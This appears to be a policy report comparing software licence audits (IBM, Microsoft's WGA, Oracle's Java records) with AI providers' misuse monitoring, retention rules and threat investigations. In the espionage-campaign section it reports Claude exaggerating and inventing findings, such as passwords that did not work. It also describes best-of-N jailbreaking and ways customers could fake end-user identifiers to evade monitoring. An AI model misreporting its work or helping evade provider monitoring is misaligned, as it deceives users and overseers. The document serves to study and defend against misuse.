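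### Auditors working for IBM

IBM usually has an independent firm carry out its audits. Saxena (2020), an IBM director, confirmed in *IBM Authorised SAM Provider Offering* that Deloitte and KPMG both do this work. Under the 2024 agreement, IBM and its auditors may check compliance at all of a customer's sites after "reasonable notice". The agreement does not specify who pays the auditor, but IBM presumably does, since it chooses the firm and starts the audit. Oracle had to pay under its contract with Mars.

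Redress Compliance (2026) objects that customers cannot veto the auditor, that nothing limits how often IBM may audit, and that nothing limits how many years of reports it may demand. Redress sells advice to customers facing audits, but the text of the agreement supports the first two objections. Customers must keep reports for only two years, which may in practice limit how far back IBM can go.

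The agreement requires IBM to have a written confidentiality agreement with the auditor. That binds the auditor to IBM but doesn't specify what the auditor may tell IBM about the customer. Business Law Today's *Key Readiness Tactics for a Software Audit, Part One* advises that customers will probably need a separate agreement with the auditor. In the TIBCO audit, KPMG reported only a count. IBM's standard terms don't limit reporting in this way, and they require customers to give further data to IBM as well as to the auditor.

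An auditor that hopes for more work from IBM has some reason to resolve doubtful cases in IBM's favour. People have long questioned the purpose of these audits. Forrester's *Licensing With The Frenemy* observed that investors expected IBM's software business to grow quickly and that audits contributed to that goal. Neither point shows that any particular count was wrong.

### Review in place of audits

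In 2019 IBM began offering selected customers an alternative, the IBM Authorized SAM Provider programme (SAM stands for software asset management). The customer hires an IBM-approved firm, which helps it measure its use and report regularly to IBM. In return, IBM does not audit customers that meet their obligations under the programme. By 2023 hundreds of customers had joined, according to KPMG's sales brochure *IBM Authorised SAM Provider Program* (2023).

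ServiceNow's *Authorized SAM Provider (ASP) integrations for IBM* records that IBM replaced the programme in January 2025 with a similar, invitation-only one called Client Value Acceleration. The approved firms are Anglepoint, Deloitte, EY and KPMG. Customers report twice a year through an online portal. Those in the old programme can stay in it until their agreement is due for renewal.

Saxena, who directed the original programme, described its terms in answers to FisherITS, a London licensing consultancy. The customer, not the reviewing firm, issues the report to IBM and may add comments, but may not change the figures to suit itself. If the customer has too few licences, it buys more on normal commercial terms, backdated to the previous report. It must report accidental installations even after removing them, but IBM does not charge for them if both sides agree that the customer never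 used the software and does not plan to.

A customer that did not meet the ILMT rules before joining can also start afresh. Anglepoint's *IBM IASP Program* advertises "no full-capacity charges regardless of historical ILMT status". Saxena gave a narrower version, in which the customer must meet the rules by the time it reports or pay for full capacity. Even that is much gentler than an audit. ITAM Review's *IBM IASP* adds that customers keep their usual discounts when they buy missing licences and that IBM waives its usual charge for past maintenance.

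Customers pay for this review, typically $50,000 to $150,000 a year according to Redress Compliance's guide to the programme. They may recover some of the fee by finding software they don't need. Deloitte's *Unlocking Business Agility* (2026) describes an American insurer that avoided more than 13% of its yearly spending with the publisher, partly by shutting down unused servers. Deloitte chose that example to sell its services, and the brochure has no figures on how often a review finds under-reporting.

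The deterrence condition helps explain why IBM can be lenient. If a reviewer sees nearly all of a customer's use, the chance of detection is close to 100%, and making the customer buy the missing licences is enough to remove the gain from cheating. But a customer could still hide servers from the firm it hired, and then the main deterrent is the risk of losing its exemption from audits.

At least two of the four approved firms also audited customers for IBM, so FisherITS asked Saxena about the conflict of interest and what stopped these firms from using what they learned as advisers to choose audit targets. Saxena replied that the issue was confidentiality rather than independence, that strict professional rules bound both Deloitte and KPMG, and that customers could sign their own non-disclosure agreements with them. The two firms could also sell the programme to a customer they had just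 audited, which Saxena thought often made sense because they already knew the customer's systems.

The answer addresses leaks but not incentives. A firm that audits a company for IBM and then offers to protect it from further audits profits from the company's fear of being audited. FisherITS also had an interest, since it sells licensing advice and was not on IBM's list. Anglepoint raises the same conflict of interest in its marketing, where it calls itself the only one of the four that is not an audit firm.

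The reviewer may also face the opposite pressure, to overlook awkward findings, because the customer chooses and pays it. Saxena wrote that IBM judged the programme mainly by customers' willingness to recommend it and did not use revenue as a measure of success. That should reduce the temptation to invent shortfalls, but it gives nobody much reason to look hard for real ones.

IBM also accepts limits on what it sees. According to Anglepoint's *A Closer Look at IBM's Client Value Acceleration (CVA)* (2025), a summary of a webinar with IBM executives, the new portal does not collect machine names or network addresses, and IBM cannot open the page with raw usage data. But customers must still submit ILMT snapshots, so it is unclear how much detail this keeps from IBM.

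### Applying the bargain to a use policy

An AI provider could copy IBM's record-keeping rules with little change. It could require an enterprise customer to keep usage logs for a fixed period, put a named employee in charge of them and produce them on request. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all designed ways for customers to hold monitoring data themselves. A customer that excludes a project from monitoring should also have to write down why, as ILMT users do. The logs should show any gaps in coverage. IBM's related tool for containers, another way of packaging software to share a machine, adds to each snapshot a file listing the programs it could not measure.

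The outside reviewer would also suit AI, because it could read a customer's prompts without passing them to the provider. The contract should state that limit, since IBM's audit terms do not. It would also help if the provider assigned the reviewer from an approved list, because the customer could otherwise choose a lenient one.

The penalty for missing records may be the most useful part of the scheme, because IBM does not have to prove what a missing report would have shown. An AI provider could likewise offer more privacy or access to a more capable model to customers that keep complete logs, and withdraw the benefit from any that do not. This would work well on careless customers. A customer running a secret surveillance project might give up the benefit to avoid showing anyone the logs, so missing records should also lead to an investigation or a suspension.

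IBM's arithmetic can't be applied to an acceptable use policy, because the policy has no unit to count. IBM can also put a tag in its own software for ILMT to find, but there is no such tag for a forbidden purpose. Two honest auditors counting cores should reach the same number, but they could disagree about the purpose behind the same prompts.

The lack of a unit also makes the penalty hard to set. IBM knows roughly what a cheating customer saves, because the saving is the unpaid licence fee, and it can charge for the whole server when the true figure is in doubt. An AI provider does not know what a forbidden use is worth to the customer. A government agency might value a surveillance system at many times what it pays for the model, and losing the account might not deter it if it could move to another provider. The AI provider also has no known maximum to charge when records are missing,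 as IBM does with the server's 64 cores.

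## Software that reports on its user: Windows Genuine Advantage and Oracle's Java download records

IBM's customers keep their own usage records until IBM asks for them, but Microsoft and Oracle have both used data they received without requesting an audit. In 2005 Microsoft began checking copies of Windows over the internet. Oracle has reportedly looked for companies that might owe it money by searching its records of who downloaded Java, a widely used programming platform.

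### What Windows Genuine Advantage checked

Microsoft launched Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA) in July 2005 to find unlicensed copies of Windows XP. Its Validation component tested a copy when the user visited Microsoft's update and download sites. If the copy failed, the user lost access to downloads reserved for genuine Windows. Its Notifications component then displayed reminders on the screen.

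Validation was designed to catch copies whose product IDs Microsoft had blocked because of known fraud, according to the *Privacy Audit Short Report*, which Microsoft commissioned from 2B Advice and TÜV Informationstechnik. Large customers such as companies and schools receive a single volume licence key for many machines. Computerwoche reported in 2006 that about 80% of early validation failures came from stolen volume licence keys.

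Each validation sent Microsoft the computer's make and model, the Windows version, the language and region settings, details of the BIOS (the software that starts the machine) and the IP address (which identifies an internet connection). It also sent the product ID and a unique number for the computer, along with hashes (codes calculated from the original values that are very hard to reverse) of the product key and the hard drive's serial number. It did not send the user's documents.

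### The contact at every start

On 6 June 2006 Lauren Weinstein, who moderated a mailing list on privacy, reported that the updated tool tried to contact Microsoft every time a computer started, even if the computer had already passed validation. In the post, PRIVACY Forum's *Windows XP update may be classified as* (2006), Weinstein also wrote that Microsoft's descriptions did not mention these connections and that Microsoft had no obvious need for them.

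Microsoft (2006) replied two days later that the tool only fetched a settings file and sent nothing beyond standard server log information. The file let Microsoft change how often reminders appeared or turn the program off. David Lazar, who ran WGA, called it "kind of a safety switch" (eWeek, *Big Microsoft Brother*, 2006). Microsoft called its failure to tell customers "an oversight" and promised to reduce the contact to once every 14 days.

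Microsoft (2006) went further on 27 June, releasing a version without the settings check. The new version came with a clearer licence agreement and an updated privacy statement, and Microsoft published instructions for removing the old version. Validation still ran from time to time. In March 2007, The Register (2007) reported that WGA contacted Microsoft even if the user cancelled its installation. Microsoft said it was recording whether installations succeeded and, if not, the number of the screen where the user had stopped.

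These reports contained very little, and a way to switch off faulty software is sensible. But users who discovered the connections had no way to know this, and Microsoft could have avoided much of the suspicion by describing them in advance.

### The spyware lawsuit

Brian Johnson, a Windows user from Los Angeles, filed a proposed class action against Microsoft in a Seattle federal court on 26 June 2006. He accused the company of breaking spyware laws and failing to disclose what WGA did, according to eWeek.

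Judge Richard Jones issued the decisive ruling in June 2009. Microsoft's licence promised not to collect personally identifiable information without consent, and the plaintiffs argued that this included IP addresses. Hunton noted that Microsoft's own online glossary listed IP addresses as an example. Jones rejected the argument because the licence did not incorporate the glossary and there was no evidence that any plaintiff had read it. He held that an IP address identifies a computer rather than a person. He also found that WGA was part of Windows XP and not separate software, according to BetaNews' *Windows XP WGA validation 'spyware' case dismissed*.

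The court refused to let the case proceed as a class action in January 2010 and dismissed the case the next month. The Register (2010) could not establish whether Microsoft had reached a settlement. Microsoft won largely because of the wording of its licence, so the ruling on IP addresses does not establish that a vendor may collect whatever it likes.

### Genuine copies marked as counterfeit

By mid-2006, 60 million PCs had failed validation, about one attempt in five. Microsoft's *Follow up*, a blog post by the WGA team, put possible false positives over the previous year at "only a fraction of a percent". Microsoft counted a case only if someone had reported it in enough detail for staff to test, so the figure excluded people who never complained.

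In January 2007 Microsoft announced that 512 million users had tried to validate Windows and that 22.3% had failed. Lazar put the false positive rate at "less than half a percent". InformationWeek's *Microsoft May Have Mistakenly Pegged Half A Million As Pirates* multiplied these numbers to get 114 million failures, of which up to 571,000 were mistaken. This calculation treats Lazar's rate as a share of failures. If he meant a share of the roughly 400 million genuine copies, up to about 2 million failures would be mistaken. The total number of failures is also uncertain, because Softpedia's *In the last 18 months, 914,177 units of counterfeit Microsoft software* (2007) gives the 22% failure rate for 2006 alone.

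The journalist Ed Bott examined 137 problem reports on Microsoft's support forum and found that 42% came from people with genuine software, according to a summary on Slashdot. People with genuine copies are more likely to complain, so this figure is not an overall error rate, but it does show that complaints about Windows Genuine Advantage deserved investigation.

In November 2006, Microsoft stopped counting machines as counterfeit when the check ran into an error. It moved them to a new category, "unable to complete validation", and no longer showed their users the warnings.

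The best documented failure began at about 3:30 pm Pacific time on Friday 24 August 2007. Microsoft accidentally sent unfinished code to its live servers, which then rejected valid product keys. Staff reversed the change within 30 minutes and assumed this had fixed everything. It fixed activation, the separate step that registers a new copy, but validation kept failing until about 11:15 am on Saturday, nearly 20 hours after the fault began. Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* gives these times and puts the number of affected machines at fewer than 12,000 worldwide.

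On those machines Windows displayed a message that the copy was not genuine and disabled some features, including the transparent desktop and part of its protection against malware. Security updates still arrived. Microsoft's *So what happened?* explains that WGA treated every copy as genuine if the servers were down, but this did not help because the servers were running and returned the wrong result. Microsoft also lacked the monitoring to notice that its repair had only half worked. In a comment under the post, a software consultant in Germany described accusing a son and a daughter's friend of stealing the licence key.

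### Oracle's record of who downloaded Java

Anyone could download Oracle's Java, often for free, but licence changes in 2019 and 2023 required many businesses to pay for versions or updates they had been getting at no cost. Since 2023 Oracle has set the price by the customer's total number of employees, including those who never use Java. The consultancy Gartner calculated that this could cost two to five times as much as before, according to Techzine's *EU to examine Oracle’s licensing practices following SAP settlement*.

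Oracle learns about companies' Java use from downloads and account histories, automatic update checks by older versions, support requests and resellers' sales data, according to Oracle Licensing Experts' *Oracle Java Licensing* (2026). It has no program inside a company's network that reports this use. The download records have the widest reach. Redress Compliance reports that Oracle has kept them since 2019 and that they contain the product, version, operating system, time and IP address. Oracle can match the IP address to a company's network, or the account to the company's email domain.

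Both firms sell help in defending against Oracle's claims. Oracle's *Data Source*, a technical document, provides some first-hand support. It describes how customers of Oracle's cloud service can search their own Java download records by version, operating system and date.

In a mid-2024 news report reposted on the forum Hack Liberty, Nathan Biggs, head of the consultancy House of Brick, said that Oracle used such records to trace downloads to companies with which it had no relationship, then emailed them to say that they needed a licence. Oracle had also begun sending Java audit letters to some of the 200 largest American companies, according to a licensing expert cited in BornCity's *Oracle plays the JAVA license card*.

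The records differ in what they can prove.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Somebody at a network address or with a certain account obtained a particular version | Whether anyone installed it, and for what |
| Automatic update check | A copy was installed on a machine at that address | Whether that use required payment |
| Support request | A named organisation with a contract asked for help | How widely it used Java |

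Download records can also miss many installations, since an administrator can copy one file to a thousand servers. Even so, most of Oracle's claims seem to rest on downloads. When clients of Redress Compliance asked Oracle in writing for the basis of its claims in 2024 and 2025, between two thirds and four fifths of the claims rested on records of obtaining Java rather than using it.

Pricing by headcount makes a weak record more valuable. Oracle needed a server count to bill Mars for its database, but one Java installation that requires a licence can support a claim for a company's whole workforce. CU Boulder's *Clarifications about Oracle Java SE subscription change* warned staff and students that buying a subscription with a university email address might trigger an inquiry and commit the university to over 10,000 subscriptions. It advised them to use a personal address for personal downloads,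 but someone hiding unlicensed use could do the same.

Oracle's terms can also change between updates of the same Java version. Earlier releases of Java 21 were free for commercial use, but Oracle changed the terms with the update of 20 October 2026, as Makhana Mornings' *Oracle JDK 21’s update puts licensing alongside patching* (2026) reports. A company that installed that update out of habit may have accepted the new terms without noticing. Foojay's *The Java 21 Doomsday Clock Countdown* (2026), a post from the rival Java supplier Azul, had warned of this in September. Java 27 is free to use in production and will receive updates on those terms until March 2027, according to Oracle's *Java Downloads*.

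Oracle's download records therefore help it choose which companies to approach, but Oracle usually needs a company's answers, or an audit clause where one applies, to prove that the company owes it money. In September 2026, the EU's competition authority was seeking information from other companies about Oracle's licensing practices, according to Reuters' *Oracle licensing practices on EU antitrust regulator's radar, source says*.

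### Privacy law and the duty to give notice

European data protection law applies to information about an identifiable person. The German privacy audit of WGA, completed in August 2007, concluded that validation and notification used no personal data as German law then defined it, because Microsoft could not trace the codes back to a person. Microsoft kept IP addresses for seven days for communication with its servers, and deleted the copy used in validation as soon as it had looked up the region. For volume licence keys, however, it stored the internet domain behind the address, so it could often tell which organisation was using the key.

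In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice later took a wider view of IP addresses than the Seattle judge had. It held that even an address that changes with each connection can be personal data if the company holding it has a legal way to get the person identified. Oracle's records are more clearly personal data where they include a work email address, which often contains an employee's name.

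The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for collecting personal data. Consent is a poor fit for licence checks at work, because it must be freely given and an employee can rarely refuse the employer's software. Another basis covers data needed for a contract with the person concerned, but the employer usually signs the licence. That leaves the vendor's legitimate interests, for which the vendor must show that it needs the data for a proper purpose and that the person's rights do not outweigh that purpose. The German auditors reasoned similarly that Microsoft needed the names of people who reported counterfeit copies, so that it could send them replacements and call them as witnesses against dishonest sellers.

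The GDPR separately requires companies to tell people why they collect data, on what legal basis and how long they will keep it. A vendor with a good reason to check licences would still break this rule by doing it secretly. The EU's ePrivacy Directive is stricter about reading information from somebody's device. It generally requires the user's consent unless the reading is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for, and a check that the vendor has been paid does not obviously meet that exception.

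### Data that a hosted model receives anyway

Microsoft had to build WGA, persuade people to install it and explain each connection the program made. An AI provider that hosts its own model needs no such program, because its API customers already send it every prompt. The ePrivacy rule on reading data from users' devices therefore matters less, and the main questions are how long the provider keeps the text, who may read it and for what purpose.

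The resulting API log is much stronger evidence than Oracle's download records because it shows what an account asked the model to do, not just that somebody obtained a program. It is also far more intrusive than WGA's description of a computer, since the people described in a prompt may have no dealings with the provider and no idea that it holds the text. A provider that processes prompts only on a customer's instructions can largely rely on the customer's legal basis, but one that reads them to enforce its own policy is pursuing its own purpose and probably needs a separate legal basis.

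Outsiders also lose a way of checking the provider. Weinstein could watch WGA's connections leave the computer and block them with a firewall. An API customer knows that its prompts go to the provider, but it can't see whether an employee opens them or whether the provider deletes them on time. It has to rely on the contract, or on somebody with access to the provider's systems. Microsoft's privacy specialists checked at least every six months that the WGA team was deleting data on schedule and not combining it with other teams' data to learn more about users. An AI provider could have its abuse monitoring checked in the same way, though customers would have more reason to trust the results if an outside auditor did it.

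## Reading API traffic for misuse: Anthropic's and OpenAI's threat investigations

API providers already hold the kind of evidence that Oracle and Microsoft had to seek out, but there is far too much of it for people to read. Customers may send many thousands of harmless requests for every one that breaks the rules. Providers therefore use software to pick out a small number of suspicious accounts, which people then investigate.

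### From a flagged request to a ban

The process starts with a classifier that scores each request, often together with the model's response. The classifier can block the response, or let it through and flag it for later review. Anthropic trains the cyber security classifiers for its Fable 5 model to sort requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign. It doesn't block all cyber security requests, because a request to find flaws in a program may come from the people defending it.

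The provider also scores accounts over time. A single request to list the services running on a network is weak evidence of misuse, since an administrator might send it. Several hundred such requests in a week, aimed at unrelated companies, look much more like preparation for a break-in. An account's score can reflect how often its requests are flagged, how fast it sends requests and whether its behaviour has suddenly changed.

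Investigators next look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details, shared network addresses or near-identical instructions, because someone who loses one account may open another and organised groups often use several at once. These links can also lead outside the provider's own systems. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, investigators connected about 70 apparently independent news sites to a single account. The sites shared the same hosting, and Anthropic traced them to a French advertising agency.

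Searching for such patterns by reading whole conversations would expose many innocent customers. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that partly avoids this. Anthropic's model, Claude, summarised each conversation and left out identifying details. Software grouped similar summaries, and Claude wrote a title and description for each group. Analysts could study the descriptions without opening the conversations, and Clio dropped groups so small that they might reveal an individual. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, which was hard to spot from any single conversation.

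Clio reduced how much staff needed to read, but it did not make customers anonymous to Anthropic, because staff still had to trace a group back to its accounts to ban anyone. Because Clio only shows groups above a minimum size, it may also never show a single customer's unusual surveillance project.

A person then reviews whatever evidence the provider has kept. Some cases start with a complaint from outside the company. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers certain features of Claude.ai, describes user reports as a second route alongside Anthropic's own detection. If the reviewer confirms a violation, the provider can warn, suspend or ban the customer, and in serious cases may also alert the victims and the authorities.

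### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate classifier flags mostly harmless requests if violations are rare. Suppose customers send ten million requests, of which 100 are violations. A classifier catches 99% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests. A second check of the flagged requests keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Violations | Harmless requests | Share that are violations |
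|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Kept by the second check | 89 | 100 | 47% |

At five minutes per flag, reviewing the output of the classifier alone takes about 840 hours, nearly all of it spent reading the text of customers who did nothing wrong. Adding the second check cuts the review time to about 16 hours but misses ten more violations.

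This result depends on the two checks making different mistakes, which is doubtful. If both are language models reading the same text, they will often misclassify the same requests. For example, a security tester's request for an exploit looks like a criminal's to both. If the second check kept 20% of the false flags, reviewers would get about 2,000 false flags and 89 true ones, so only 4% of the flags would be correct.

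A check that uses different evidence, such as the customer's identity or a complaint from a victim, is more likely to be independent. Account scores also help, but less than they would if errors were random. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless account that sends 1,000 requests should get about one flag, and with random errors the chance of ten or more would be below one in a million. In practice, false positives depend on the customer's work, and a firm that tests its clients' security may set off the classifier all day.

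Anthropic has published error rates for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In January 2025 it reported that one version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 38,000 extra refusals in every ten million requests, and needed 23.7% more computation. A version from January 2026 refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 5,000 requests in ten million, and used about one-fortieth of the computation of one of Anthropic's earlier designs.

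Running costs therefore no longer look like a serious obstacle to checking every request, at least for this kind of content. The error rates may not carry over to clauses that forbid a purpose, because instructions for making a nerve agent can be judged dangerous without knowing who asked for them or why.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known investigation of this kind began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed accounts using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful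 of them.

Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". This fits the case for scoring accounts as well as requests, because many of the individual tasks looked like ordinary security work. The traffic was also unusual. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could type. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote back, a sign that it was sorting through stolen files rather than answering questions.

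Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Anthropic did not disclose how long the campaign had run before the company noticed it. Claude kept track of its work across sessions lasting several days, so the campaign lasted at least that long. The group broke into some of its targets before the monitoring caught it, although the monitoring may have limited what the attackers took.

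During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Its threat intelligence team used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Afterwards, the company improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Some outside researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can use to check their systems for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica it was hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else. Others questioned how useful the automation was if most of the attacks failed. Anthropic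 also had to correct its first public summary, which had given the peak request rate as thousands per second.

Some of this criticism is fair. Anthropic's report names no victims and offers no technical evidence for blaming China, so outsiders have to trust the company on both the attribution and the 80 to 90% estimate. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its model was capable and its monitoring worked. But it volunteered that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The doubts mostly concern how autonomous and important the campaign was, and they give little reason to think that the misuse didn't happen.

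### Later cases from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, GTG-10007, targeted about 50 organisations in fields such as education, energy, health care and finance, as well as several governments. Anthropic believes the group's Chinese-speaking members probably lived in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group took student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also got into a retailer's live systems.

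Much of the group's work continued while its members were away. Thirteen AI agents gathered published material on a schedule, and other agents looked for unknown flaws in security products. One of these projects produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, so the group presumably had access for at least that long. Anthropic banned the group's accounts and added monitoring to find related activity. Anthropic's description of the case does not explain what first drew attention to the group. Sustained activity is a useful sign of misuse, but a provider that relies on it can detect misuse only after some has already happened.

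Anthropic found another operation described in the same report after a tip from researchers at INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project, who track Russian influence in Africa. An account in the Central African Republic was producing pro-Russian material for a radio station, and its Russian-speaking user was also keeping records on opposition politicians. Most of the output looked like the work of a local journalist, so the text alone might not have revealed the operation.

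OpenAI's recent reports are mainly about propaganda. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russians used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and help run a sham research centre. The centre hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These staff wrote much of the centre's published material without ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not have found all of the operation in its own logs.

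In August, OpenAI traced AI-generated social media posts to a much larger Russian campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) links the posts to a supposed think tank in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. As in Anthropic's case of the 70 news sites, investigators had to combine the provider's records with public evidence.

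The companies chose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its own are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. These reports therefore show that monitoring can uncover serious violations, but not what share of violations it finds. OpenAI's two reports concern ChatGPT accounts, so they reveal less than Anthropic's about businesses that build on an API.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

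Anthropic's enforcement totals rose sharply in 2026.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year. People appealed at almost the same rate, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become more willing to admit them. Some appeals will also concern earlier bans.

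The 42,000 reversals are a rough minimum for the number of mistaken bans. If everyone banned were as likely to be innocent as those who appealed, the number would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. A careful estimate would require reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans.

The newer total still does not separate API accounts from consumer ones. It may also include people whom Anthropic banned only for signing up from an unsupported country, and a single operator may have opened many of the accounts. Each ban would count equally, whether the account was a hospital's API account or one of a spammer's many free ones.

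Anthropic submitted 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, about an eighth of OpenAI's total. The gap may simply reflect differences in how many people use each company's products and how many images they upload.

Anthropic attributes about 84% of its reports to hash matching, in which software compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It attributes another 13% to a classifier that looks for new images. Matching works well because investigators have already identified the images. No comparable library exists of prompts that prove unlawful surveillance, so a provider has to rely on classifiers and human judgement to detect it.

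### Many end users behind one key

An API key is a secret code sent with each request to identify the customer's account, so requests from all the customer's end users arrive under the same key. Suppose one of a writing app's 10,000 users uses it to write fraudulent emails. The provider sees a few bad requests in a large and mostly innocent stream, which may not be enough to raise the account's score. If the provider does notice, it can suspend the app, which cuts off the other 9,999 users too, or ask the app's owner to find the culprit.

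Stolen keys cause a similar problem, because the traffic appears to come from the paying customer. Anthropic found that criminals had used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political groups entirely on stolen keys. The campaign had 42 targets, and the hacktivist got inside at least 14. A provider that acts on the account score alone may punish the victim of a theft, and an audit of that customer's contracts and stated purpose would find nothing wrong.

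Anthropic and OpenAI both let API customers attach an end-user identifier to each request, and both advise against using a real name or email address. OpenAI recommends a hash of the username or email address. The same input always produces the same hash, so the provider can see, for example, that 40 flagged requests came from one person without learning who that person is. It can then ask the customer to deal with that user, or block that identifier and leave the rest of the product running.

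The method depends on the customer's honesty. A customer that wants to hide what its users do could send a new identifier with every request, or the same one for everybody. The provider might notice either pattern, but it can't check that each identifier corresponds to a real person. An end user can also open a second account with the customer and get a new identifier. Someone using a stolen key outside the customer's product has no reason to send a valid identifier, although requests that suddenly lack one could help reveal the theft.

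Hashing also protects privacy less than it may appear to, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for matches, unless the customer adds a secret value before hashing. Even so, identifiers are easy to supply and would make enforcement much more precise. A provider could reasonably require them from resellers and other customers with many end users, and check them against the customer's own records if the contract has an audit clause.

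### The November 2026 release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay disclosing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers fell short of what Anthropic thinks stronger models need, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

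The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in starting to train the next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended).

The reason for the release pause is that a more capable model needs a classifier with a lower miss rate. If a classifier misses one violation in a hundred, that violation can do more harm when the model is more capable. A provider can lower the miss rate by flagging more requests, but it would then flag more legitimate ones too, so customers who do security work would be refused more often and reviewers would have more innocent text to read. To avoid this trade-off, the provider needs a better classifier or better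 evidence about who is making the requests.

In the cases it reported in September, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, two of its most capable models. It says Mythos has safeguards that greatly limit harmful cyber work. This record is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic's newer models, but investigators can only report the misuse they notice, and the company's decision to hold back later models suggests that it did not want to rely on that record.

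Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Anthropic's pause on releasing its next model delays sales, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news.

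## Compulsory 30-day retention: Anthropic's rule of June 2026 and its costs

Investigators can look for patterns across requests only if someone has kept them. Until June 2026, most API customers accepted that their provider would keep their requests for about a month, and some of the most cautious had negotiated an exemption. Anthropic then withdrew the exemption for its most capable models. Less than three months later, it began restoring the exemption for some customers.

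### Exemptions before June 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft commonly stored API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but exempted approved customers. OpenAI and Anthropic called this exemption zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft called its Azure version "modified abuse monitoring", under which it neither stored a customer's prompts nor let its staff review them.

Banks, hospitals and law firms had practical reasons to want zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that a company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all its own customers, update contracts and audit the storage. ZDR avoided much of that work, although some data could still be kept. For example, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because American law requires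 it to report them, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

Some customers got the same protection through Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service through which businesses rent models from several makers. Before June 2026, prompts sent to Claude through Bedrock stayed inside Amazon's systems, and Anthropic never saw them. Many companies' lawyers and security reviewers had approved Bedrock because of that promise, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS still stores no text from older Claude models such as Opus 4.8, according to its *Data retention* page.

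### What the rule requires

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) records that staff sent the company's leaders a report on 29 March about how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. The rule took effect on 9 June with the release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use, and Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for approved partners (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic required 30-day retention of every prompt and response on both models, and on any later model of similar capability. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of each.

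Anthropic said it introduced the rule because some misuse, such as the espionage campaign of 2025, is visible only across many requests. Another example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Anthropic also expected the retained data to help it reduce false positives, and it promised not to train models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety.

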